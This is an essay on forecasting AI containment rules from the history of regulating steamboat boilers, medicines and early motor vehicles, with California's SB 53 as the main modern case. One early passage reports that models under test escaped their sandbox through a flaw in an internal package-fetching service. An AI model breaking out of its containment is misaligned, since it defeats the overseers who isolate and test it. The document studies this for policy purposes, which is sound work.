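# Forecasting AI containment rules from the history of regulating hazardous technology

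## What a containment rule is and what it means to predict one

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. They run many of these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which a system should not be able to reach outside machines. If a company is testing an unreleased model this way at the end of 2026, what will the law require of it five years later, and can anyone predict that from the risks visible now? Steam boilers, nuclear reactors and gene splicing raised similar questions, and people at the time recorded what they expected, so we can check how accurate their predictions were.

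Containment means keeping a dangerous thing inside a controlled space while people work with it. A containment rule is any binding requirement about how a developer isolates, monitors, tests or reports on an AI model it controls, whether or not it has released that model. An early example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its content is already in dispute. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI company OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year before. A 2025 forecast of California's next rule based on the companies' positions at the time would have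 relied on a position that OpenAI later changed.

### Containment in laboratories and in computing

"Containment" has its most settled meaning in biology. *Principles of Biosafety*, a chapter from an older edition of the US government's laboratory safety manual, distinguishes two kinds. Primary containment protects the staff and the room they work in, through good technique and safety equipment. Secondary containment protects the world outside the laboratory. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* counts practices and procedures as part of containment, along with physical barriers.

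AI developers also use layers of containment: the sandbox, the company's own network around it, monitoring software, and staff who can stop a test. A sandbox often has an opening, because a model that writes software needs software packages to work with. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a sandbox whose only link to the open internet was an internal service that fetched such packages. In July 2026, models under test got out through a flaw in that service. The comparison with microbes is weaker here, because a model may get out by using the ability its developer is trying to measure, whereas a microbe gets out through a torn glove or a badly kept filter.

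Lawmakers are most concerned about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Brookings describes them as large, general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. A statute needs a more precise definition, so California uses a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the amount of calculation used in training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, sets it at more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started training one, so the law can apply to a company before it has a finished model.

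Much of the activity a containment rule has to cover happens before a model has customers. Developers use their models inside the company before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, which is called internal use. SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

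### The forms a rule can take

SB 53 is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. Legislatures move slowly and often leave details to an agency, which writes regulations under the authority the statute gives it. Legislators bargain over how much authority to delegate. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power, and under the final text the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature once a year.

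An agency can also adopt technical standards that engineering societies and industry bodies have written for their own members. A regulation does this by naming the standard, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. According to guidance from the Federal Register, the US government's journal of regulations, agencies do this mainly to make privately written standards enforceable, and the adopted text has the force of law. In PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials*, for example, the agency that oversees the transport of dangerous goods adopted the latest boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The Penn Program on Regulation (2022) notes that a company may therefore owe duties whose wording appears only in a private association's copyrighted collection and not in the public code. A forecaster who watched only the legislature would miss such a rule.

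A rule can also be a condition of funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes safety guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that takes NIH support for such research must apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, including projects that NIH does not pay for. *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), a guide to the local committees that review this work, adds that town ordinances or other agencies may require compliance even where NIH funding terms do not. Without such a requirement, a company that takes no public funds is not bound by the guidelines. That limit would matter a good deal for AI, because private investors pay for most frontier training.

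Courts can make rules without waiting for a legislature, by deciding who pays after something has gone wrong. Under negligence, a company is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable however careful it was. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of the analogies people use for AI, explains that judges tend to extend existing doctrine to a new technology by comparing it with something familiar, and that the parties to a lawsuit then argue over which comparison fits. If a court found that a developer had isolated its model carelessly, other developers would learn something about how to build a sandbox.

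A voluntary standard is not a containment rule until something else makes it binding. Biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories, can easily look like law to outsiders, but CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes its guidance as advisory, while acknowledging that some people may use it as regulation. Safety frameworks for AI also began as voluntary documents. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published them, judged that the reporting was too uneven to protect the public, and made publication compulsory for the largest companies.

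### Five questions to put to a forecast

A forecast of a containment rule covers which harm the rule addresses, whom it binds, what legal instrument it uses, how strict it is, and when it comes. Each part can be right or wrong separately.

Some of these are harder to specify than they seem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a dispute over whom to bind as central to frontier AI policy. Lawmakers could regulate the models themselves, which puts the burden on developers, or the ways people use them. A law about uses might not cover sandboxes at all. How strict a law is often depends on its definitions. A law may require companies to report dangerous incidents but set a high reporting threshold, meaning the conditions an incident must meet before the duty applies. SB 53, for example, makes loss of control of a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

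A prediction can be right about one part of a rule and wrong about the others. Suppose that in 2000 a company raises a fast-growing strain of salmon in net pens off the coast. A newspaper columnist predicts that by 2005 the legislature will pass a statute requiring every salmon farm to hold a license, which it can lose, because escaped fish will breed with wild ones. In 2012 the fisheries agency issues a regulation on escapes that requires the makers of nets, not the farms, to meet a minimum mesh strength, with a small fine for those who fall short. The columnist was right about the harm but wrong about who would make the rule, when, what form it would take, whom it would bind, what it would require, and what the penalty would be. In conversation this would probably still pass for a successful prediction, since the government did regulate escapes, but it would have misled a farmer who spent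 five years preparing for a license.

Predicting a whole rule is difficult even for a good forecaster. If a forecaster has a 70 percent chance of getting each of the five questions right, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. In practice the answers are related, since a licensing scheme, for example, usually needs a statute behind it. The chance of getting all five right would therefore be between 17 and 70 percent.

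### Foreseeing the danger and foreseeing the law

California's recent history suggests that foreseeing a danger is not enough to predict the law that will address it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, and both bills addressed catastrophic harm from frontier models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, recounts that SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure, and legislators weakened it before it passed. According to the Assembly committee, they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of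 reportable incident to those that actually do harm. The danger had not shrunk in the meantime, and even someone who understood it perfectly in early 2024 could not have worked out any of those figures from it.

Rules also regulate proxies for the danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how laws on emerging technologies often rely on proxy terms and metrics to serve an underlying purpose, and how such rules can fail. SB 1047, for example, covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a training run of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If so, the bill would have covered a model trained in 2024 but not the same model trained in 2029, though it would be just as dangerous.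 The bill let a state agency revise the compute threshold after 2026 but not the dollar threshold.

If the risk does not determine the details of a rule, they often come from an older body of law. The Institute for Law & AI observes that lawmakers who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which does not cover dangers that arise during development. They would then leave out containment without debating it. Framing may have only a limited effect, though. The same review cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read a description of crime as a virus gave more weight to public-health measures than those who read a description of it as a beast, but most of the virus readers still preferred law and order. European Union regulators also relied on an older model when they treated broadband like the old telephone monopoly, which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI)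 argues deterred investment in rival networks. If regulators generally do this, the best guide to a new rule may be the rule for whatever the new technology most resembles, and the risk itself may be a poor guide.

Legislators may also pass the expected rule because they fear a harm that never occurs.

### Which cases get cited

Past technologies are the natural place to test all this, but much depends on who picked them and why. Failed expectations make better stories than ones that came true, so writers who want to draw lessons for AI tend to pick the failures. *Boiler Wrecks* sorts the American steamboat acts, the food and drug laws of 1906 and the red flag laws for early road vehicles into regulation that failed to prevent harm and regulation that caused harm of its own. It argues from these cases that regulation succeeds only when it includes technical expertise, central oversight and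 some means of adapting. That may well be right, and the three successive steamboat acts even allow some comparison within a single case. But a list of failures can't establish what makes regulation succeed, because it leaves out the laws that worked.

Political scientists call this selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments repressed labor, and concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with their growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for 56 percent of the variation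 in growth. Across the wider developing world, the figure was 7 percent, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher.

The East Asian result is the more worrying for anyone who argues from history. Specialists on the region picked those countries by geography, but the region was growing unusually fast, so the effect was much the same as picking them for their growth. Fame could bias the choice of hazardous technologies in a similar way. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI. Vermeer didn't choose these cases because they failed, and finds real successes among them. Still, cases probably become famous because something in them surprised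 people, which usually means that somebody's forecast was wrong. The lesson people draw from a famous case may also be wrong. For example, an essay from RWTH Aachen University argues that it is too simple to say, as people often do, that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Geddes's remedy is to identify every case to which a claim should apply and study all of them or a random sample. Nobody has such a list for hazardous technologies, and anyone compiling one would first have to decide what counts as a fulfilled expectation. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that debates about the problem can stall over how to define the outcome and what to compare it with. Without a list, it is impossible to draw a random sample or calculate an overall success rate for forecasts of this kind.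 The history that follows instead deliberately includes cases in which the early view held. It applies the same five questions to each case, so that a forecast can be counted as right about the harm but wrong about the instrument.

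## Steam boilers and medicines from 1817 to 1962

Americans argued over steamboat boilers for 35 years before Congress passed a law that clearly reduced explosions, and enough records survive to compare what people proposed with the rules they got. A boiler poses a literal containment problem because it holds water and steam under pressure next to a fire, and if the metal gives way, everything comes out at once. The standard boiler on the Mississippi and its tributaries was an iron cylinder about 42 inches across. Two flues, pipes carrying hot gas from the furnace, ran through the water inside it. As long as water covered the flues, they stayed cool enough to keep their strength.

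### What people expected of the law

In June 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, killing several of the crew and scalding most of the others. A year later Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel to investigate steamboat safety. *The Future Of An Explosion*, a history in the magazine Invention & Technology, recounts that the panel could not work out why boilers exploded. It still recommended putting two safety valves on each boat, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and testing boilers the way gunmakers tested their barrels. The state legislature ignored this advice, but Congress took up both ideas in 1852.

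In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce rejected the argument, made by steamboat owners and their defenders, that no law was necessary. They held that owners and engineers already had good reason to be careful, because an owner whose boat blew up lost the boat and the engineer was usually standing beside the boiler. The committee replied that owners ran their boats through agents, who might take a good dividend as proof of good management. It added that insurance reduced owners' losses but not the danger to passengers, and that engineers got used to the danger and stopped noticing it. The committee knew of 272 steamboat accidents in the United States, which had killed 1,921 people, 886 of them in boiler explosions.

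Some people expected a ban on high-pressure boilers after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824 and killed 13 people. Members of the House discussed one, but the session ended before they settled on anything. A ban might have missed much of the problem. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people than those of high-pressure boilers up to the early 1830s.

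Historians disagree about whether contemporaries thought Congress had the power to act. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, describes doubts about federal authority as the most serious obstacle to a law, and the historian John G. Burke had argued much the same in 1966. Mashaw (2008), a legal historian, reexamined Burke's evidence and found it weak. A House committee began an 1832 report by doubting that Congress could prescribe how anyone built a boat, but it soon dropped the point and proposed a licensing bill. Burke also cited a letter from the Treasury Secretary as evidence that owners denied the government's right to interfere, but the Secretary complained only that they would not cooperate. The Supreme Court had treated navigation as part of interstate commerce since *Gibbons v. Ogden* in 1824, and Mashaw found no constitutional argument in Congress when the steamboat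 laws passed. On this evidence, the constitutional obstacle looks smaller than Burke claimed. A forecaster who took that obstacle seriously would have expected the states to regulate instead. Several tried, starting with Alabama in 1826, but their laws could not reach boats that crossed state lines.

The danger did not determine the form of the law either. France and Britain had the same boilers, but Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* shows that the French government set safety standards for them while the British government left industrialists to regulate themselves. The Senate committee admired the French code, which required two safety valves and discs of an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. Both devices appeared in American law twelve years later. Before that law passed, an American could have learned a good deal about its technical content from the French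 rules, but nothing about when Congress would act or whom it would put in charge.

### The experiments and the Act of 1838

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress had no bill ready, so the House asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate. He gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, for experiments it had estimated would cost about $1,500. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

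The institute built a small glass boiler, so that the experimenters could watch the water, and a larger iron one set in a brick furnace. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. A boiler burst even when they raised the pressure slowly, though river engineers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst one. Adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further, which contradicted the theory that the water would flash into steam and blow the boiler apart. The experimenters also found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the French alloys, which made them less reliable as safety devices. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube.

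The institute's 1836 report on explosions recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Few people on the rivers read it because, according to Langlois and colleagues, the institute printed only 500 copies apart from the version in its own journal. In 1840 the Senate committee still attributed explosions to water running back onto red-hot flues and suddenly turning to steam, which is close to the theory that the tests had contradicted.

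The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House did not act on it. On April 25 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The Senate committee later put the deaths at 120, and Langlois and colleagues put them at 151. Explosions killed another 130 people on the *Oronoko* and 138 on the *Pulaski* that spring, though historians tend to credit the *Moselle* alone with prompting the House to act. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on July 7.

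The Act was short and left most technical questions open. Owners had to have an inspector appointed by a federal judge examine their hulls once a year and their boilers every six months. The owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection. The inspector gave his opinion on whether the boilers were sound, but the Act did not specify how he should judge them. Otherwise, Congress relied on punishment after accidents. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence cost a life faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

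### Why boilers went on exploding

The inspections were often worthless. The Senate committee heard of inspectors who signed certificates without going aboard, taking the captain's word that everything was in order. The Act did not require a pressure test, so inspectors seldom made one, and a visual check could not find hidden weaknesses in the iron. Mashaw, citing an 1848 report by the federal Commissioner of Patents, adds that inspectors competed for the five-dollar fees and that operators of boats traveling long distances could choose the most lenient inspector.

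Prosecutors brought only 18 cases under the Act in its first decade. Nine ended in conviction, and the government then reduced or cancelled six of the nine penalties. Juries disliked convicting an engineer of manslaughter for simple carelessness. The presumption of negligence seems to have been little more effective. Langlois and colleagues found that few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. The Commissioner of Patents had heard that the rule was driving responsible owners out of the business and leaving it to worse ones.

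The Act's one rule about operating a boiler was precise, but Congress wrote it before understanding how boilers failed, and it may even have caused explosions. It required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But low water was a bigger danger at a landing than high pressure. On most boats the main engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so when the boat stopped, the boilers got no new water while the fire kept burning. Opening the valve let out steam and used up the remaining water faster, which left the flues exposed and overheating. Consistent with this account, 19 of 23 explosions on British steamers happened as the boat was stopping or just as it started again.

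### The Act of 1852

By the late 1840s there were many ideas for a better law. A bill in the 28th Congress (1843–1845) would have let engineers run their own board, choose the inspector and test boilers with water pressure. The Commissioner of Patents wanted licenses for engineers but otherwise preferred heavier civil liability, with insurers setting the technical standards. On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River and at least 70 people died. Congress's amending act became law 33 days later. Its opening sections deal with fire, pumps and lifeboats, but most of its boiler rules had been circulating for years.

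The new law set as its standard a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, with a working pressure limit of 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by its strength compared with that one. A wider cylinder of the same plate is weaker in proportion to its width, so a boiler 48 inches across would rate at about 96 pounds. Before a boiler entered service, and every year afterward, the inspector filled it with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, or 165 pounds for the standard boiler. Water is safer than steam for this test because it hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails leaks or tears instead of exploding.

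Rules about water replaced the valve rule. Boats needed a reliable supply to the boilers, whether or not they were moving, to keep the water four inches above the flues. An engineer who let it fall below three inches committed an offense unless an unavoidable accident caused the drop. Ironmakers had to stamp their plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Engineers and pilots needed a license, which they renewed each year and could lose for failing to tell the inspectors about a serious accident. They had to report damage that endangered life even if no one was hurt, which is a lower threshold than SB 53 sets for reporting loss of control of an AI model.

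Congress also created an inspection service. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who met at least once a year to make rules, and the local inspectors under them received salaries instead of fees. It is unclear whether Congress kept the presumption of negligence. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress removed it at the owners' request, but the 1852 Act does not mention it and repeals only earlier provisions that conflict with the new ones.

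| Proposal | What it asked for | What Congress did in 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia panel, 1817 | A locked second safety valve and boiler tests | Required tests, and let inspectors take one valve out of the crew's control |
| House discussion, 1824 | A ban on high-pressure boilers | Allowed them, with a pressure limit |
| House committee, 1832 | Tests every three months at three times working pressure | Required yearly tests at one and a half times |
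| Senate Committee on Commerce, 1840 | Well-paid inspectors with duties fixed by law, but no central board because the country was too large | Created salaried inspectors and a national board |
| Bill before the 28th Congress, 1843–45 | A board that engineers ran themselves | Had government inspectors license the engineers |
| Commissioner of Patents, 1848 | Licensed engineers, heavier liability, standards set by insurers | Required licenses but relied mainly on inspection |

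People had proposed nearly every part of the 1852 system beforehand, but no single proposal came close to the whole. Of the five questions, contemporaries did best on the harm. They correctly expected the law to bind owners and captains, though few seem to have foreseen duties for ironmakers. They were divided on the instrument, and the Senate committee ruled out the national board that Congress later set up. They also misjudged the strictness. The committee of 1832, for example, proposed a test twice as severe as the eventual one. Nobody in 1817 could have predicted that Philadelphia's council would have to wait 35 years for the law.

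Because river traffic was growing fast, Langlois and colleagues divided deaths from explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew traveled. Averaging their yearly figures gives about 0.29 deaths per million person-miles from 1825 to 1838, 0.09 from 1839 to 1852, and 0.03 from 1853 to 1860. The rate was already falling before 1838, and when the researchers allowed for that trend, the age of the boats and crowding, they could detect no effect from the 1838 Act. They did find an effect from the 1852 Act. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 predicted from the earlier pattern. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, to 0.0022 against 0.0037. Some of the reduction may have been due to a new pump that kept feeding water while a boat was docked, which spread in the years just before the Act.

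So steamboat travel was getting safer per mile both times Congress acted. A forecaster who used the size of the risk to predict when the law would pass would have chosen a date around 1830, the worst year in the series, when the political result was a research grant.

Some of the technical detail that officials adopted was poor. In 1850 a steamboat captain, Thomas Haldeman, watched the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans and wrote that such disasters would never stop unless Congress required the Evans safety guard, a device that used a melting alloy to warn of an overheated boiler. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), the Treasury had fitted the guard to hundreds of boats by 1855. It apparently did not work well, and engineers, who thought it took away control of their own machinery, had forced it out of use by the early 1860s. Explosions had become rarer in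 the meantime, so Haldeman was wrong about both the need for a law requiring the guard and the value of the guard itself.

The numbers in the 1852 Act changed too, with a later steamboat act setting the ceiling at 150 pounds. The system could still fail badly. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded near Memphis and killed over 1,700 of them. Carrying more passengers than the inspectors' certificate allowed was already illegal. In February 1871 Congress passed a new steamboat act that put enforcement under a stronger central authority.

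### Factory boilers, insurers and the engineers' code

The 1852 Act covered passenger steamboats but not ferries or tugs. Factory boilers had no federal rules, although one exploded about every four days in the 1860s. In 1866 a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Because the company paid for explosions, it had a reason to prevent them. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents had hoped for a similar arrangement on steamboats, although insurers had by then stopped covering boiler explosions there. His forecast came true 18 years later, but for factory boilers.

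Private inspection gradually took on some of the force of law. In Philadelphia, the city's chief inspector had to accept certificates from an insurer that state law had authorized to inspect boilers. In 1883, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled in *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co*, a case that arose after an explosion killed a child, that such a company was liable for damage caused by a negligent inspection and a false certificate. Even careful inspection did not prevent every explosion. American Machinist reported that an insurance inspector named Shields was killed in Rochester, New York, when a boiler that had already passed an internal inspection exploded while he was chatting with the attendant. Hartford counted 365 explosions across the country in 1897, though by then there were far more boilers.

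On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a crack in a seam where two plates overlapped. An overlapping seam keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the metal bends slightly each time the pressure rises and falls, and eventually it cracks where the overlap hides the damage. Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 to write rules for building boilers. Other states began to write their own, so a manufacturer might have to build the same boiler differently for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and completed a common code in 1914. For larger boilers, the code required the plates to meet edge to edge under riveted straps, which keeps the shell round.

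States then adopted the engineers' code as law. This privately written standard came 62 years after Congress created a federal inspection service in 1852. A forecaster at that time would naturally have expected factories to get a federal service too, rather than a private standard enforced by state governments. Technical detail tends to come late, as the seam rule shows, because engineers first have to find and explain the kind of failure it addresses. Understanding was not enough to make Congress act quickly, however. In 1836 the Franklin Institute published most of what Congress needed to know, but Congress took another 16 years to use it.

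### Medicines and the bill that was ready

Political scientists call a sudden, visible accident or scandal that puts a problem on the political agenda a focusing event. The explosions of the *Helen McGregor* in 1830 and the *Moselle* in 1838 were both focusing events, but Congress had no bill to pass after the first, while the Senate had already passed one before the second. Drug law also shows that the effect of a focusing event depends heavily on which proposals already exist, including bills written for another purpose.

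The US drug law of 1906 banned mislabeled medicines but let companies sell new ones without safety tests. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a replacement that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had helped draft. The bill dealt mainly with false advertising, worthless remedies, cosmetics and food. Makers of patent medicines and newspapers that depended on their advertising fought it, and four years later Congress had still not passed it.

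In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors had been giving as tablets and powder. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because the label called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

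President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938. The usual account that the deaths rescued a stalled bill is largely true, but the 1933 bill lacked the most important clause for drugs, which Congress added after the deaths. Under that clause, section 505, a company had to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the government did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

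That rule was in force when the William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In November 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide injured around 10,000 children worldwide, but the existing safety rule prevented most of the harm it could have done in the United States. Fewer than 20 children were injured there, some of them through tablets that Merrell had given doctors to try on patients.

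Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on drug prices since December 1959. His 1961 bill would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years. Medical witnesses had complained that companies were selling drugs that did not work, so the bill also required proof of effectiveness. By June 1962 his opponents had stripped out much of the bill in committee. In July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on its front page, and President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill on October 10.

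The 1962 law omitted the patent provisions. Its main new requirement was that companies show, with evidence from well-controlled studies, that a drug did what they claimed. This would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Other parts of the law did respond to the thalidomide disaster. A drug could no longer reach the market simply because the review deadline had passed. The law also tightened control over experimental drugs, and companies had to ensure that doctors obtained patients' consent in most cases.

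A forecaster in 1936 who relied on Copeland's bill would have correctly predicted a new statute that bound manufacturers, but would have expected it to address false claims more than untested drugs and would have missed the safety review. A forecaster in early 1962 who relied on Kefauver's original bill would have correctly predicted the effectiveness requirement but wrongly predicted patent licenses. Someone who looked only at thalidomide would have predicted stricter safety testing and missed the effectiveness requirement, which changed the industry most. None of the three could have predicted when the laws would pass. The 1938 Act came about eight months after the first sulfanilamide deaths, and the 1962 law came less than three months after a newspaper story about thalidomide, which the FDA had already kept off the market.

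## Cars, aircraft and the legal standard of care from 1865 to 1977

The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited self-propelled vehicles on British roads to 10 miles per hour in the country and 5 in towns, more than 20 years before Karl Benz built his first motor car. Most of these vehicles were traction engines, heavy steam engines that moved slowly from farm to farm to plow and thresh. A second Act in 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles per hour and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The men who promoted this Act wanted more engines on the roads, although *Boiler Wrecks* compares it with California's SB 1047 and treats it as a warning about legislating from fear.

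### A rule for frightened horses

Under the 1861 Act, the Home Secretary could restrict or ban engines in any district where they caused danger. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary in 1865, had never banned them, but in several places he had allowed them only at night, usually from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. Farmers could hardly use them at those hours. Hansard also records the Earl of Hardwicke's complaint in the House of Lords that appeals to the Home Secretary had almost put a stop to the engines. The bill replaced the Home Secretary's power with fixed national rules and lowered the speed limits. A forecaster who expected Parliament to help the farmers would have been right, but probably would not have predicted that the same bill would impose a limit of 4 miles per hour.

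Members mostly feared that engines would make horses bolt. They also worried about engines nine feet wide meeting carts in lanes of twelve or fourteen feet, and in a later debate recorded in Hansard, one member said that ordinary roads could not stand the wear. These fears had some basis, since Grey knew of fatal accidents. But engines had run through the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and the Earl of Caithness had driven one 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without, he said, frightening a single horse.

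The 60-yard distance between the engine and the man walking ahead of it was guesswork, and nobody in either debate cited a trial of any of the distances discussed. One member wanted the man 100 yards ahead, another wanted him immediately in front of the engine, and a third said that at 100 yards he might as well be in the next parish. The Commons voted 90 to 32 to make 60 yards the maximum. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that the man could then walk five yards ahead and warn nobody. The final Act made 60 yards the minimum and required the man to carry a flag, which Hardwicke had not mentioned when he described the bill.

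One member, a Mr. Warner, thought the public's real protection was better-built engines and the owner's liability for accidents. Grey added a clause preserving the right to sue. Both ideas were closer to the law of the next century than the clause requiring a man to walk ahead of the engine.

In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag and reduced the distance that someone had to walk ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards, though local authorities could still insist on a flag. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) describes how Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, annoyed the police by having his son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil. *Boiler Wrecks* credits an Act of 1896 with ending the flag requirement. The mistake is understandable, because ministers in 1896 described the flag as if it were still the general rule.

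The legal definition of a locomotive did more damage than the flag requirement. It covered any vehicle powered by steam or other mechanical means, which in 1865 meant a traction engine. By 1896, according to Lord Harris's speech in Hansard, the courts had applied it to a motor tricycle, which therefore needed three attendants. Parliament had used mechanical power as a proxy for size, weight and noise, and the proxy failed when engineers learned to build small engines.

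Harris, who introduced the government's bill to free lighter vehicles from existing restrictions, admitted that he was legislating "somewhat in the dark", since Britain had no experience of them. The bill's weight limit began at two tons and rose to four in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* set it at three tons and limited speed to 14 miles per hour. The Act also let a government department, the Local Government Board, set a lower speed limit and regulate how people built and used the vehicles. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, A. J. Mundella had urged members to keep speeds and wheel widths out of the statute so that officials could change the rules as the invention developed.

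The members of Parliament who spoke on the Locomotives on Highways Act in 1896 worried more about roads, bridges and the cost of repairing them than about people. Dr. Tanner, an Irish member, predicted that a £250 car would break down within a fortnight. The Act became law on August 14. Three days later, a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London struck Bridget Driscoll, who became the first pedestrian in Britain killed by a motor car.

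The old speed limits still applied to heavy vehicles in 1916, when Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* advised employers that a locomotive could not exceed 4 miles per hour, or 2 in a town. Commentators have long blamed the Acts for Britain's late start in making cars. *Boiler Wrecks* repeats this claim without trying to prove it. The lost time was probably closer to ten years than thirty, because there was no practical petrol car before Benz.

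The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) warns that early rules for AI may also target the wrong harm. It says the authorities of the first steam railways feared passengers would suffocate at 20 miles per hour and neglected exploding boilers, but it gives no source. The Red Flag Act is a better-documented example. It is also more discouraging for forecasters, because the harm it addressed was real when Parliament acted and stopped mattering once horses left the roads.

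### Licenses, insurance and the design of the car

The rules that lasted addressed harm to people, and Parliament and American legislatures added them one at a time. Britain required drivers to hold a license from 1904, but anyone old enough could buy one, and the driving test became compulsory only in 1935. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and Britain did so in 1930. Compulsory insurance ensures that drivers who owe damages can pay them, though it does not directly prevent crashes. Lawsuits against steamboat owners had often been pointless because the owners could not pay.

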